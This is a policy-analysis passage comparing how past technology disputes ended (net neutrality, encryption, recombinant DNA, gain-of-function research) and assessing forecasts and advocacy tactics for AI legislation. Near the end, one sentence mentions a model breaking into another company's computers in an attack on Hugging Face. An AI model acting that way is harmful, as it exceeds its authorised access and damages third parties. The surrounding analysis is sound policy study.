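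Courts had made these reversals easy by accepting, under the Chevron doctrine, any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous law. Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the same appeals court therefore upheld both the 2015 rules and their repeal, although Congress had not changed the statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit, a different appeals court, suspended the new rules that August and struck them down on 2 January 2025, writing in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations". Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) reports that four public interest groups declined to appeal because they thought the political climate was too hostile.

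According to the Congressional Research Service, the providers' victory probably left the FCC unable to override state rules in California, Washington and New York, because an agency with no authority over a subject can't displace state law on it. The law firm Perkins Coie says these state laws influence what providers do nationwide.

Several bills of 2019 and 2020 offered a compromise that would have written basic net neutrality into law without treating broadband like telephone service. The House instead passed a bill, 232–190, to restore the 2015 rules in full, and the Senate never considered it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Net Neutrality Debate*.

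The net neutrality dispute does not meet condition (c). The 2024 order spared providers price regulation, but they mainly wanted to avoid being regulated in the same category as telephone companies. Condition (b) is also doubtful, because Comcast and Verizon had already defeated earlier versions of the rules in court and were not new opponents. The 2015 rules lasted nearly three years and so pass the two-year test in condition (d), but they were repealed under the next president. This suggests that two years is too short a test where policy changes with the presidency.

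### Encryption ended in a win for one side

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for telephones that would encrypt calls while the government kept a copy of each key. Two agencies would each hold half of every key and release the halves to police with legal authority. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called this a "voluntary program", but officials planned to buy so many of the devices that the rest of the market would adopt them too.

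Opposition was immediate, and much of it was new. Only two of the 320 comments the government received were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). Young digital rights groups worked with Apple, IBM, cryptographers and hackers, and one electronic petition gathered more than 50,000 signatures. In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, showed that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking government access, which ended the proposal.

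The administration also had export controls. Americans could use any encryption at home, but few companies wanted to make a separate, weaker product for everyone else, so the export limit also weakened what they sold at home. For years the limit was a 40-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to break. In January 1997 someone broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that speed a 56-bit key would have lasted up to 26 years. But computers got faster, and by July 1998 a privacy group had shown, for less than $250,000, that 56-bit keys were vulnerable too. Like the 10^26 threshold in AI law, the limit was a fixed number while computers kept getting faster.

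The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* traces the US government's retreat from export limits on encryption. From December 1996 companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to add "key recovery" within two years, so that a third party would hold a spare key for the police. An observer in 1997 could reasonably have called this a hybrid settlement, with longer keys for industry and access for the police. In September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition, and a year later it announced that it would end nearly all the export limits.

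The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption products of any key length to non-government buyers almost everywhere. Developers of free, open-source encryption only had to tell the government where they had posted the code. The government still required a technical review before sale, some reporting, and licences for many sales to foreign governments.

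Kehl and colleagues, who favour strong encryption, conclude that its defenders "got virtually everything for which they had asked". The Congressional Research Service agrees that industry was satisfied, but reports that privacy groups still found the rules cumbersome. The final rule fails at (c) because the government had started the dispute to get access to keys and got none. On a generous reading, the reporting duties could count as the National Security Agency's share of a compromise, since it had wanted to know what companies exported and to whom.

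The same period also produced a real compromise. In 1994 Congress required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap, as the FBI wanted, but privacy advocates won a clause saying that the companies need not decrypt what customers had encrypted themselves. That law is still in force. Much the same opposition produced both results, six years apart, so who organised can't by itself explain why one dispute ended in compromise and the other in a nearly complete defeat for one side.

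Explanations for the defeat differ. Kehl and colleagues emphasise the campaign. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists four causes that scholars have proposed: spreading knowledge of cryptography, court challenges, conflict between the White House and Congress, and industry's fear of losing foreign sales. It finds little research on how much each mattered. It also cites a 2003 argument that the White House knew Congress would act if the administration did not. That seems overstated for 1999, because although the main House bill had 257 cosponsors, five committees produced conflicting versions, two of which gave the president more power over exports.

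The spread of foreign products probably mattered most, because it gave the campaign an argument that officials couldn't answer. A June 1999 George Washington University study found more than 800 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them strong. American law also allowed people to export code printed in a book but not the same code on a disk. In 1998 a Swiss company used such a book to build its own version of Pretty Good Privacy, a popular American program, and a Dutch firm sold it under the same name.

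### Recombinant DNA had its compromise first

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. These included experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned a few kinds of experiment, but they applied only to researchers whose institutions took federal money.

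The guidelines gave cautious scientists real restrictions and let the others get back to work. They survived the change from President Ford to President Carter and still exist in revised form, so they pass (c) and (d).

They fail at (b) because most of the organised opposition came afterwards. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, then allowed them early in 1977 with extra safeguards. That year members of Congress proposed binding national laws, but scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed. Neither the Cambridge dispute nor the push for national laws can have produced a compromise that already existed, but fear of Congress may have. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, write that the scientists at Asilomar asked for NIH oversight because they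 feared Congress might legislate, which is Patashnik's point about the mere threat of a backlash.

From 1978 the NIH loosened the rules in stages, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special approval. The lack of any of the feared accidents over years of experiments explains this better than the industry winning back what it had conceded, which the dates alone might suggest. It also helped that scientists had a large say in the committee that advised on the changes.

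### How the forum shapes attention

When genetic engineering moved from laboratories to farms in the 1980s, the question of who should regulate it came back. In 1986 the Reagan administration, again worried that Congress might pass a special law, divided regulation among three existing agencies and created no new rules. Nisbet and Huge collected 767 articles on plant biotechnology that the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* published between 1978 and 2004, and scored each from 0 to 2 on nine ways of presenting the subject, such as regulation, markets, ethics or political conflict.

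The two newspapers' coverage of plant biotechnology rose to 31 articles in 1987, fell below 20 a year for most of the 1990s, and peaked at 155 in 2000. That September, campaigners found StarLink, a genetically modified maize approved only as animal feed, in taco shells, and companies recalled millions of boxes. Even that year, the newspapers printed far more articles, 774, on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody fight. StarLink's maker lost about $100 million, but American regulation barely changed.

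Nisbet and Huge attribute much of this to where policy is decided. Agency decisions involve few participants and technical arguments, so science and business reporters cover them, and readers see little conflict. Many more groups take part in debates in Congress and the White House, and political reporters cover these debates in terms of who is winning and losing. Between 2000 and 2002, business reporters wrote 32% of the plant biotechnology articles and political reporters wrote 12%. During the 2001 fight over stem cell research, which reached the president, political reporters wrote 25% of the articles, and conflict scored 1.02 on the same scale, about twice its level in the biotechnology coverage. In Europe, where consumer, labour and environmental groups took part in the decisions, governments adopted labelling and blocked most new products for years.

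This fits the policy monopoly described in punctuated equilibrium theory. The evidence is weaker than the precise scores suggest, because Nisbet and Huge measured the articles but took the history of the forums from other scholars, and they covered one subject in two newspapers. Politicians may also have stayed away because the public was calm, in which case low attention was as much a cause of the quiet forum as a result of it.

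American disputes over frontier AI have already moved from the agencies to Congress, governors and election campaigns. If Nisbet and Huge are right, these disputes can no longer follow the quiet, stable course that plant biotechnology took in the United States.

### Gain-of-function research settled, then came apart

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous or contagious to learn how it might evolve. After a run of accidents at federal laboratories, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group asked in July 2014 for limits on the riskiest experiments. Within weeks, researchers who thought the work was safe and necessary formed a rival group, Scientists for Science. On 17 October, the Obama administration paused new federal funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS.

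The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework under which a panel would weigh the risks and benefits of any project likely to create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen before the department funded it. The framework restored researchers' funding and gave their critics a review that many researchers had resisted.

This episode is the best match among the four disputes. It meets every condition in the right order, and the framework outlasted a change of president in 2021. The framework may have lasted partly because it was rarely used, since critics complained that officials sent very few projects to the panel.

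Suspicion that Covid-19 had begun in a laboratory in Wuhan, which had received some American research money, turned a quarrel among scientists over gain-of-function research into a political cause, taken up particularly by Republicans. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May Trump signed an order that halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, ended it in countries such as China, and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. After a settlement that had lasted seven years, policy began to swing as it had on net neutrality, and the pandemic contributed more to that change than anything advocates did in 2014.

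### What separated the disputes that settled from those that swung?

| Dispute | Did the parties divide? | Who decided | Could government still control the technology? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | Sharply | The FCC, then a court | Yes | Fails at (c) |
| Encryption | No, both parties had critics of the controls | The White House and Commerce Department | Hardly, by 1999 | Final rule fails at (c) |
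| Recombinant DNA | Little | The NIH, with scientific advisers | Yes, through grants | Fails at (b) |
| Gain-of-function | Little until Covid, then sharply | The health department, then presidents | Partly, through grants | 2017 framework passes |

Party division best fits the swings in policy. Net neutrality policy reversed whenever the presidency changed parties, and gain-of-function policy became unstable only after the parties had taken sides. In the encryption fight, conservatives such as Senator John Ashcroft and liberals such as Senator Patrick Leahy both opposed the administration. Privacy groups warned that a later president could undo the 2000 encryption rule because it was only a regulation, but President George W. Bush kept it.

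Which body makes the decision also matters, though these cases can't separate its effect from that of party. A president can choose which party holds a majority at the FCC, so its rules soon change when a new president takes office. The NIH took advice from scientists who stayed when presidents left. But the NIH is part of the health department, which also answers to the president, and the NIH's independence lasted only while presidents had no reason to intervene.

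How a technology dispute can end depends partly on whether governments can still control the technology. Internet providers own cables in American streets, so the government can impose net neutrality, repeal it and impose it again. Officials couldn't recall encryption code once foreigners had it, so a later government would have gained little by restoring export controls. Governments can't recall published AI weights either, but they can track the chips that frontier developers depend on. Disputes over published models may therefore end as the encryption dispute did, while rules on developers could continue to be imposed and repealed.

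### Four cases are not a sample

This section covers these disputes because people remember them and know roughly how they ended, which favours dramatic cases. By contrast, a large plant biotechnology industry grew up in the United States under rules that never became a major political fight. A fair sample would include many cases like that, as well as some so quiet that nobody has written their history.

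The table also has too few cases to show what caused the swings. Its three yes-or-no factors make eight possible combinations, and four disputes can cover at most half of them, so almost any explanation would fit.

People also tend to pick the analogy that suits them. Kehl and colleagues wrote their history in 2015 to argue against giving police a way into encrypted phones. An opponent of limits on open weights can cite the same events, a supporter of voluntary restraint can cite Asilomar, and someone who wants Congress to legislate can cite the FCC's reversals. Each argument leaves out something inconvenient. Encryption spread without giving criminals a weapon, so we can learn little from its history about a model that might. The scientists at Asilomar depended on public grants, whereas AI companies answer to investors. And a net neutrality law would not have ended the reversals if the next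 Congress had repealed it.

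## How well can such outcomes be forecast?

Four famous disputes are too few to estimate probabilities from. Predicting a compromise means predicting that the sides will settle, what they will agree to, when they will agree and whether the settlement will last. Political scientists have good evidence on how often policy changes, but hardly anyone has tracked the answers to the other questions.

### How often does policy change?

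The best figures come from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), for which Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues took a random sample of organisations from Washington's lobbying records, weighted towards the busiest. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the federal issue that lobbyist had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to how much a public health programme paid social workers, and they followed each for about four years.

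After two years, policy had not changed on 68 issues, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 17. After four years the counts were 58, 13 and 27, so no change was still the most likely result. "Modest" meant a small change, usually negotiated, that gave advocates only part of what they wanted. That is close to a hybrid settlement, and it was the result on 13% of the issues after four years. Some of the significant changes must have included concessions too, so the share of hybrids could be higher than 13%, but it can't exceed the 41% of issues where policy changed.

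The odds of policy change also fell with time. Policy changed on 31% of the issues in the first two years and on about ten of the remaining 68 (15%) in the next two, assuming that no early change was fully reversed.

The usual clues did little to predict which issues would change. Media attention and party conflict made almost no difference. A side seeking change had a 17% chance of success within two years if it was weak in money and staff relative to its opponents, and 32% if it was strong, but the advantage was gone after four years. Organised opposition had no detectable effect on whether challengers got what they wanted. This is some evidence against the view that a backlash shapes the result, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

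The White House's position was the one strong clue to whether policy would change. Where the administration defended existing policy, the estimated chance of change within two years was 6%, compared with 24% on other issues. Where it pushed for change, significant change followed within two years on seven of twelve issues. Trump's failure to get Congress to override state AI laws is therefore unusual, but not extremely so. Baumgartner and colleagues call the search for a single predictor "a fool's errand".

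### Can a model pick the bills that pass?

Congress offers a much larger sample. Nay (2017), in *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model*, counted 68,863 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015, of which 2,513 (under 4%) became law, and built a model to estimate each bill's chances.

Nay's model learned the typical wording of enacted bills and of failed ones, then compared every sentence of a new bill with both. It combined the result with facts such as the sponsor's party, seniority and committee seats, and the number of cosponsors. In each of seven tests, Nay trained the model only on earlier Congresses and tested it on the next one.

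Simple accuracy is a bad way to judge such a model, because someone who says that every bill will fail is right 96% of the time. A better measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Forecasters average the score over many questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

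| Forecast | Average Brier score | Chance of ranking an enacted bill above a failed one |
|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate | 0.035 | 58% |
| Model, using the bill as introduced | 0.029 | 85% |
| Model, using the latest version | 0.021 | 96% |

The model reduced the Brier score by 17% for new bills and by 40% when it used the latest version of the text. The text of 87% of bills didn't change because they went no further, so a revision is itself a sign that a bill is moving. This probably explains part of the larger reduction.

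The model's forecasts also followed bill numbers, which can be misleading because a bill's contents can change completely. Obama's health reform became law as H.R. 3590, which had started as a short bill on housing tax for military families. The model gave that early text a 23% chance of becoming law, but the law eventually passed under that number was on a different subject. A bill can also die because Congress has put its contents into another.

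### Scoring the odds on SB 1047

On Manifold, a site where people bet mostly with play money, traders were estimating Newsom's decision on SB 1047 around 20 September 2024, nine days before the veto. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* gave a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of the bill becoming law without one. The Brier score for the veto forecast is:

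(0.77 − 1)² = 0.053

A forecast based on Newsom's usual veto rate would have done far worse. He vetoed nearly 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024 (CalMatters, 2025), and a 16% forecast would have scored (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71. In an online discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant asked why anyone would go so far above the usual rate. Another replied that Newsom wanted to be president and so cared more about national opinion than state legislators did.

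A year later, Newsom's signing record was a better guide than the prediction market. Nobody seems to have run a large market on SB 53 itself, but Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* was still at 52% on 13 September, the day SB 53 cleared the legislature. Newsom's record implied a chance of more than 80% that he would sign. The Manifold market had only 13 traders, so its price may have been out of date.

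### The record on other AI questions

The table scores the odds on six questions, the first four of which are settled. I counted New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, as an AI safety law.

| Question | Odds | When | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law (Manifold) | 23% | September 2024 | No | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 (Manifold) | 47% | June 2025 | Yes | 0.28 |
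| New York does so in 2025 (Manifold) | 24% | June 2025 | Yes | 0.58 |
| The US or California requires licences to train large models before 2026 (Manifold) | 21% | June 2025 | No | 0.04 |
| Congress overrides state AI laws by 3 January 2027 (Manifold) | 24% | March 2026 | Not by early December | 0.06 if it doesn't |
| A federal AI safety law passes by the end of 2026 (Polymarket) | 13% | May 2026 | Not by early December | 0.02 if none does |

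The four settled forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10% every time, on the assumption that laws rarely pass, would have scored 0.41. Four questions are too few to judge the sites, and the scores depend heavily on the date the forecasts are taken. New York's odds, for example, had risen to 63% by September, after its legislature passed the RAISE Act.

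Most of these markets were tiny, and a price that a few small bets can move is only a little better than one person's opinion. Struct, which tracks the real-money site Polymarket, records $554,000 of trading on SB 1047 by 519 people, but only 17 people traded on Manifold's question about a California law in 2025. The Polymarket odds in the last row come from *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (Miller, 2026). Earlier that month they had fallen seven points in a day to 23%, and Orrery's *The market moved* shows about $151 of trading.

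Forecasts of the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws are harder to score. Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts without betting, opened its question, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision*, the day before the Senate vote. The 0.1% forecast shown there dates from after the vote, when everyone knew the answer. Gundani (2025) recalls in *AI Regulation and Federalism* that the moratorium briefly "appeared likely". But in June Vice President JD Vance said he didn't think it would make the final bill, according to IAPP's *Further doubt cast over viability of proposed US state-level AI law moratorium*.

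Vance was right, and so were the traders who bet against the preemption provision, though not always for the right reason. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025), one trader argued that the Senate would have to break its own budget rules to pass the measure. Cruz rewrote it to fit the rules, and it failed because his deal with Blackburn collapsed. According to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), the 99–1 vote came less than a day after the deal was reported. A lucky forecast can earn the same Brier score as a well-reasoned one, so it takes many questions to separate luck from understanding.

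### What will it contain, and will it last?

To forecast what a settlement will contain, someone has to write a question about a text that doesn't exist yet. The person running Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) clarified its rules five times in twelve days as the Senate weakened the measure, explaining that a penalty of $500 million per state would not count as a ban but that $40 billion might. Manifold's *Will California AI bill (SB-1047) be signed into law* was a rare attempt to forecast a single provision, since it could resolve YES only if the bill kept its shutdown requirement. The main SB 1047 market excluded any similar bill that passed later, so its traders could not bet on what became SB 53.

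Questions about durability are rarer still. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* counts a law that has taken effect even if it is later repealed. Yet whether a law is repealed helps show whether it was a lasting settlement or a temporary swing in policy. In the lobbying study, advocacy continued after the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues. One exception was a law to protect hospital staff from needle injuries, which passed without a vote against it and which nobody has tried to repeal. By contrast, both sides kept lobbying after Congress voted to phase out the estate tax. Whether anyone is still paying lobbyists to undo a law is probably a better guide to its future than the size of the vote that passed it.

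### What did the experts expect?

Predictions that Congress would fail to act, or that a quarrel would go on, have done well:

- In 2024 Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, said he was sceptical that Congress would regulate AI safety (IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*). It still had not done so by December 2026.
- In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the dispute over state and federal power to continue, because the same dispute had blocked privacy law for years. Republicans were trying again by November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.

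More specific predictions have done worse. In 2023 Grady and Castro expected fear of generative AI to fade, but in October 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. After the moratorium failed, the newsletter article *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (2025) suggested that a two-year version might have had a better chance. The three-year version of June 2026 offered far more in return, but House Democrats resisted it within hours. In late 2025 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 72% chance that a new US law would regulate powerful open models more tightly than closed ones before 2028. There is a year left, but so far Washington has put its restrictions on closed models.

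The political scientist Chinnu Parinandi made a more careful forecast in *Making AI policy*, a Niskanen Center podcast from August 2025. He expected states to start copying each other's laws and thought a national regulator might follow. New York copied much of California's AI law within months. He wouldn't say when a national regulator might come, and none has been created so far.

Vague wording makes some predictions impossible to score. The *State of AI Report*, a yearly industry review, predicted that Trump would issue an "unconstitutional" order banning state AI laws. The order he signed that December did not ban them, and only a court can decide whether it was constitutional. Traders in Manifold's *SOAI#10* market bet mainly on how the review would grade its own prediction.

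These examples are not a fair sample, because people quote predictions that turned out strikingly right or wrong. Still, most of the correct predictions were that things would stay as they were, which the base rates also suggest.

### Why are dates so hard to predict?

AI policy often changes after a model does something alarming, and experts are poor at predicting when that will happen. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) give the example of a set of research-level mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI would be unable to solve for several years. OpenAI's o3 soon solved over a quarter of them, whereas earlier models had solved 2%.

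Even a forecaster who knew exactly how often alarming events happened could not say when the next one would come. If the chance is 20% every year, the average wait is five years, but there is a 36% chance of an event within two years and a 33% chance of none within five.

Forecasting is also difficult because so many bills compete for attention. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* (2025) counted 1,064 AI bills in the states in one year. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens more by September 2026. Leaders may not make time for a bill until alarm passes some level. Below that level nothing visible happens, so an observer can't tell whether the bill is one incident or ten away from a vote.

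Election dates are known in advance, but the results decide who sets the agenda. Elections also give politicians a reason to wait. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Congress had mostly given up on AI until after that year's election. Congress passed no general AI law in the following year either.

Forecasters can predict the direction of policy correctly but get the timing wrong. In spring 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will the U.S. Senate pass the recently proposed legislation* gave the Senate an 11% chance of restricting prediction markets by 1 June. The Senate missed that date and passed its first limits on 19 November, according to *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The bill covers bets on war and death. An earlier proposal would have banned bets on government actions, which could also have closed the markets on AI bills.

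### Can a forecast change the result?

Political forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict, because politicians and lobbyists read them. Kolt and colleagues describe this kind of effect as "performative prediction". Their example is software whose house price predictions buyers and sellers use to set prices.

Political forecasts can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. If donors and legislators hear that a bill will fail, they may stop working for it, which makes failure more likely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78*, in August 2024, that if Newsom let it be known he opposed SB 1047, the bill probably wouldn't even reach his desk. A confident forecast of success can bring out opponents who had not been paying attention.

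Suppose, for illustration, that opponents respond so strongly that a bill's real chance of passing is:

chance = 0.9 − 0.5 × published forecast

Suppose a site publishes an 80% chance that a bill will pass, and opponents respond by mobilizing, which lowers the chance to 50%. If the site then corrects its forecast to 50%, opponents relax and the chance rises to 65%. In this example, only a forecast of 60% stays accurate after people read it, and finding that number requires knowing in advance how they will react. Nobody has measured this effect for AI bills. Small play-money markets probably don't influence governors, but lobbyists' beliefs about a bill's prospects might.

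Forecasts that influence outcomes are also harder to score. If a forecasting site publishes an 80% chance that a bill will pass, and opponents mobilise in response and defeat it, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64. A forecaster who gave the same probability because they misjudged the bill would get the same score.

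## How should advocates use the pattern?

Forecasters can't yet predict when an AI bill will pass or what it will contain, but advocates still have to decide how much to ask for, whom to work with and when to settle. People who believe in the backlash-and-compromise pattern often conclude that they should demand more than they want, because they expect the settlement to land somewhere in the middle. Groups that want strict rules and companies that want none can both use this tactic.

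### Asking for more than you expect

Some researchers think a radical group makes its moderate allies look reasonable, which they call the positive radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments, one on animal rights (1,116 people) and one on climate change (1,656). Participants first read about a group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied separately, then all read the same description of a moderate group. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

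When the other group used radical tactics, support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. A radical goal had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but it reduced support for the group that held it. The animal rights group scored 4.46 when it wanted better farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all use of animals.

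An advocate who asks for a very strict bill has a radical goal but ordinary tactics, so these experiments provide little support for this strategy. It may still have some merit, because other survey experiments have found that people see a moderate policy as closer to the centre after hearing about an extreme one on the same side.

The effect of radical tactics is also in doubt. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment with 8,001 French adults, in which blocking transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the protesters, the movement and climate policies, and did not increase support for a more moderate group. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. More coverage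 of a radical climate group was temporarily associated with warmer comments about a moderate one in left-leaning outlets, for about a month, and with colder comments in right-leaning outlets.

Moderates probably benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the radicals. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, doubts that AI safety groups could make that distinction clear, because they share funders and opponents would point that out.

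Salespeople use a related tactic, the "door in the face", in which they make a huge request, wait for a refusal, and then ask for what they wanted. Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* describes the original 1975 experiment. When researchers asked people on an American campus to take young offenders on a day trip to the zoo, 17% agreed. When they asked first for two years of weekly volunteering, everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip.

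The finding has held up better than many in social psychology. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in Cologne and found similar rates of agreement, as described in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* reports that the Cologne study had 410 participants, while the 1975 study had only 72.

But it is easy to say yes to a request on a campus path. *'Door-in-the-face' strategy leads to verbal, but not behavioral compliance* (Donovan, 2012) reports on a review of 35 years of studies, which found that the tactic reliably got people to agree but had only a small, statistically insignificant effect on whether they followed through (a correlation of 0.126). This matters to lobbyists because they need legislators to keep their promises.

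Advocates also meet the same legislators repeatedly. The Program on Negotiation describes a later experiment in which 180 students bargained twice in pairs as buyers and sellers. Sellers who noticed that their buyer had used the tactic trusted the buyer less, opened the second round with tougher demands and got better results. Politicians will presumably notice the tactic more often than students do.

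Two AI disputes offer a rough check, and neither shows a concession winning over many legislators. When proponents cut the proposed ban on state AI laws from ten years to three and offered safety audits in return, House Democrats still rejected it within hours. In California, the milder SB 53 won about the same Senate vote as SB 1047, although the governor signed it after vetoing the earlier bill.

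A large first demand can also provoke opposition from people who would otherwise have stayed out of the dispute. SB 1047 passed the California Senate almost unanimously before investors and start-up founders organised against it, and the ten-year ban drew in state attorneys general and Republican governors. A sponsor who demands much more than they would settle for faces this extra opposition and gains only some room to retreat. Advocates who want the strict version have a better reason to ask for it.

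### Designing a rule that attracts fewer enemies

The opposite tactic is to write the rule so that fewer people want to fight it. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) gives eight strategies for this. Its advice is for supporters of policies that help scattered or poorly organised people, as most AI safety rules do.

Two of the eight strategies concern who pays for a programme. Advocates can make it more progressive once it is established, and can rely on taxes people barely notice. Neither has an obvious use in regulating AI developers. Three others deal with opponents, by weakening the institutions that support groups living off special favours, splitting opponents' interests, and bringing in members of the other party. The remaining three are to check for a likely backlash while drafting, to notice when a rule threatens people's identity or status, and to balance a party's base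 against its less committed supporters.

Splitting opponents has the clearest record in AI policy. The European Union exempted most open-source developers from some duties, and California limited SB 53's heavier duties to companies with large revenues. Colorado's 2024 act instead put duties on employers, banks and hospitals across the state, and the state replaced it before it took effect. Opponents of regulation made the same mistake with the ten-year ban, which threatened child safety groups, musicians and state officials at once.

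The drawback of splitting is that each exemption leaves some companies uncovered. A safety group should ask whether those are the companies it worries about. Small employers probably aren't, but a well-funded laboratory with no revenue might be.

Identity probably matters most with open-source developers. Many of them see publishing their work as a public service, so a rule that treats it as reckless offends even those it would barely burden. Sponsors could involve these developers early in the drafting. Slater credits this approach with improving several California bills.

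Low visibility is harder to recommend because it requires officials to hide a policy's burdens from the people who bear them, and because it can backfire. The White House was sued for keeping its 2026 framework for testing frontier models secret.

Patashnik writes that the strategies can "load the dice" in favour of lasting change but can't completely neutralise opposing coalitions. He argues for them from past cases and gives no success rates, so advocates should treat the list as questions to ask about a draft.

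### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

People who want AI regulation disagree about why. Some worry about discrimination and jobs, others about human extinction. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, suggest that these groups use an idea from constitutional law, the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and leave open why. It suits cases where the underlying disagreement won't end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas say that such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and they propose trying them on military AI, disinformation and the publication of risky research.

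They also think a divided field loses influence. In nanotechnology, for example, a public quarrel in 2003 between the scientists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the subject to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

Coalitions have a practical reason to let each group argue in its own way. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial by the Social Change Lab, which randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. A coalition that required every member to lead with extinction would probably move fewer people to act.

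Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses. The agreement may break down when circumstances change, because nobody worked out its limits. It may end a debate that would have led to a better policy. And if members agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", they may not have agreed on anything of substance.

The third weakness matters most in law, because a vague word can hide a conflict until somebody has to enforce the rule. Any supporters of SB 53 who thought its incident reports would cover a model breaking into another company's computers learned that they didn't only after the attack on Hugging Face. Coalitions can easily check for such conflicts by writing down five or six hypothetical events and asking each member whether the draft should cover them.

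Coalitions of this kind are also better at stopping laws than at writing them. Leicht points out in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that unions and child safety groups could easily oppose a ten-year ban, since it threatened the laws each of them cared about most. They have much less reason to spend effort on rules for frontier models. If a company offers to support a child safety bill provided its sponsors drop a clause on catastrophic risk, the AI safety group's allies may accept.

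### Having the text ready

Policy windows are short, so advocates who start drafting after an alarming event are usually late. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argues on behalf of the protest group PauseAI that campaigners, too, must be able to use an opening before it comes. PauseAI has an interest in this argument because the post asks for donations, and the group's largest protest drew 300 people.

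In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht (2026) expected Congress to do little before the November elections, then to have a brief opening to legislate early in 2027. He expected that opening to close late in the year, when presidential primary campaigns begin and politicians prefer arguing to passing laws. The first prediction has come true. He advises advocates to attach technical ideas to subjects voters already care about, because negotiators drop free-standing clauses first. For example, a child safety bill could require tests for deception and flattery in chatbots instead of relying on age checks.

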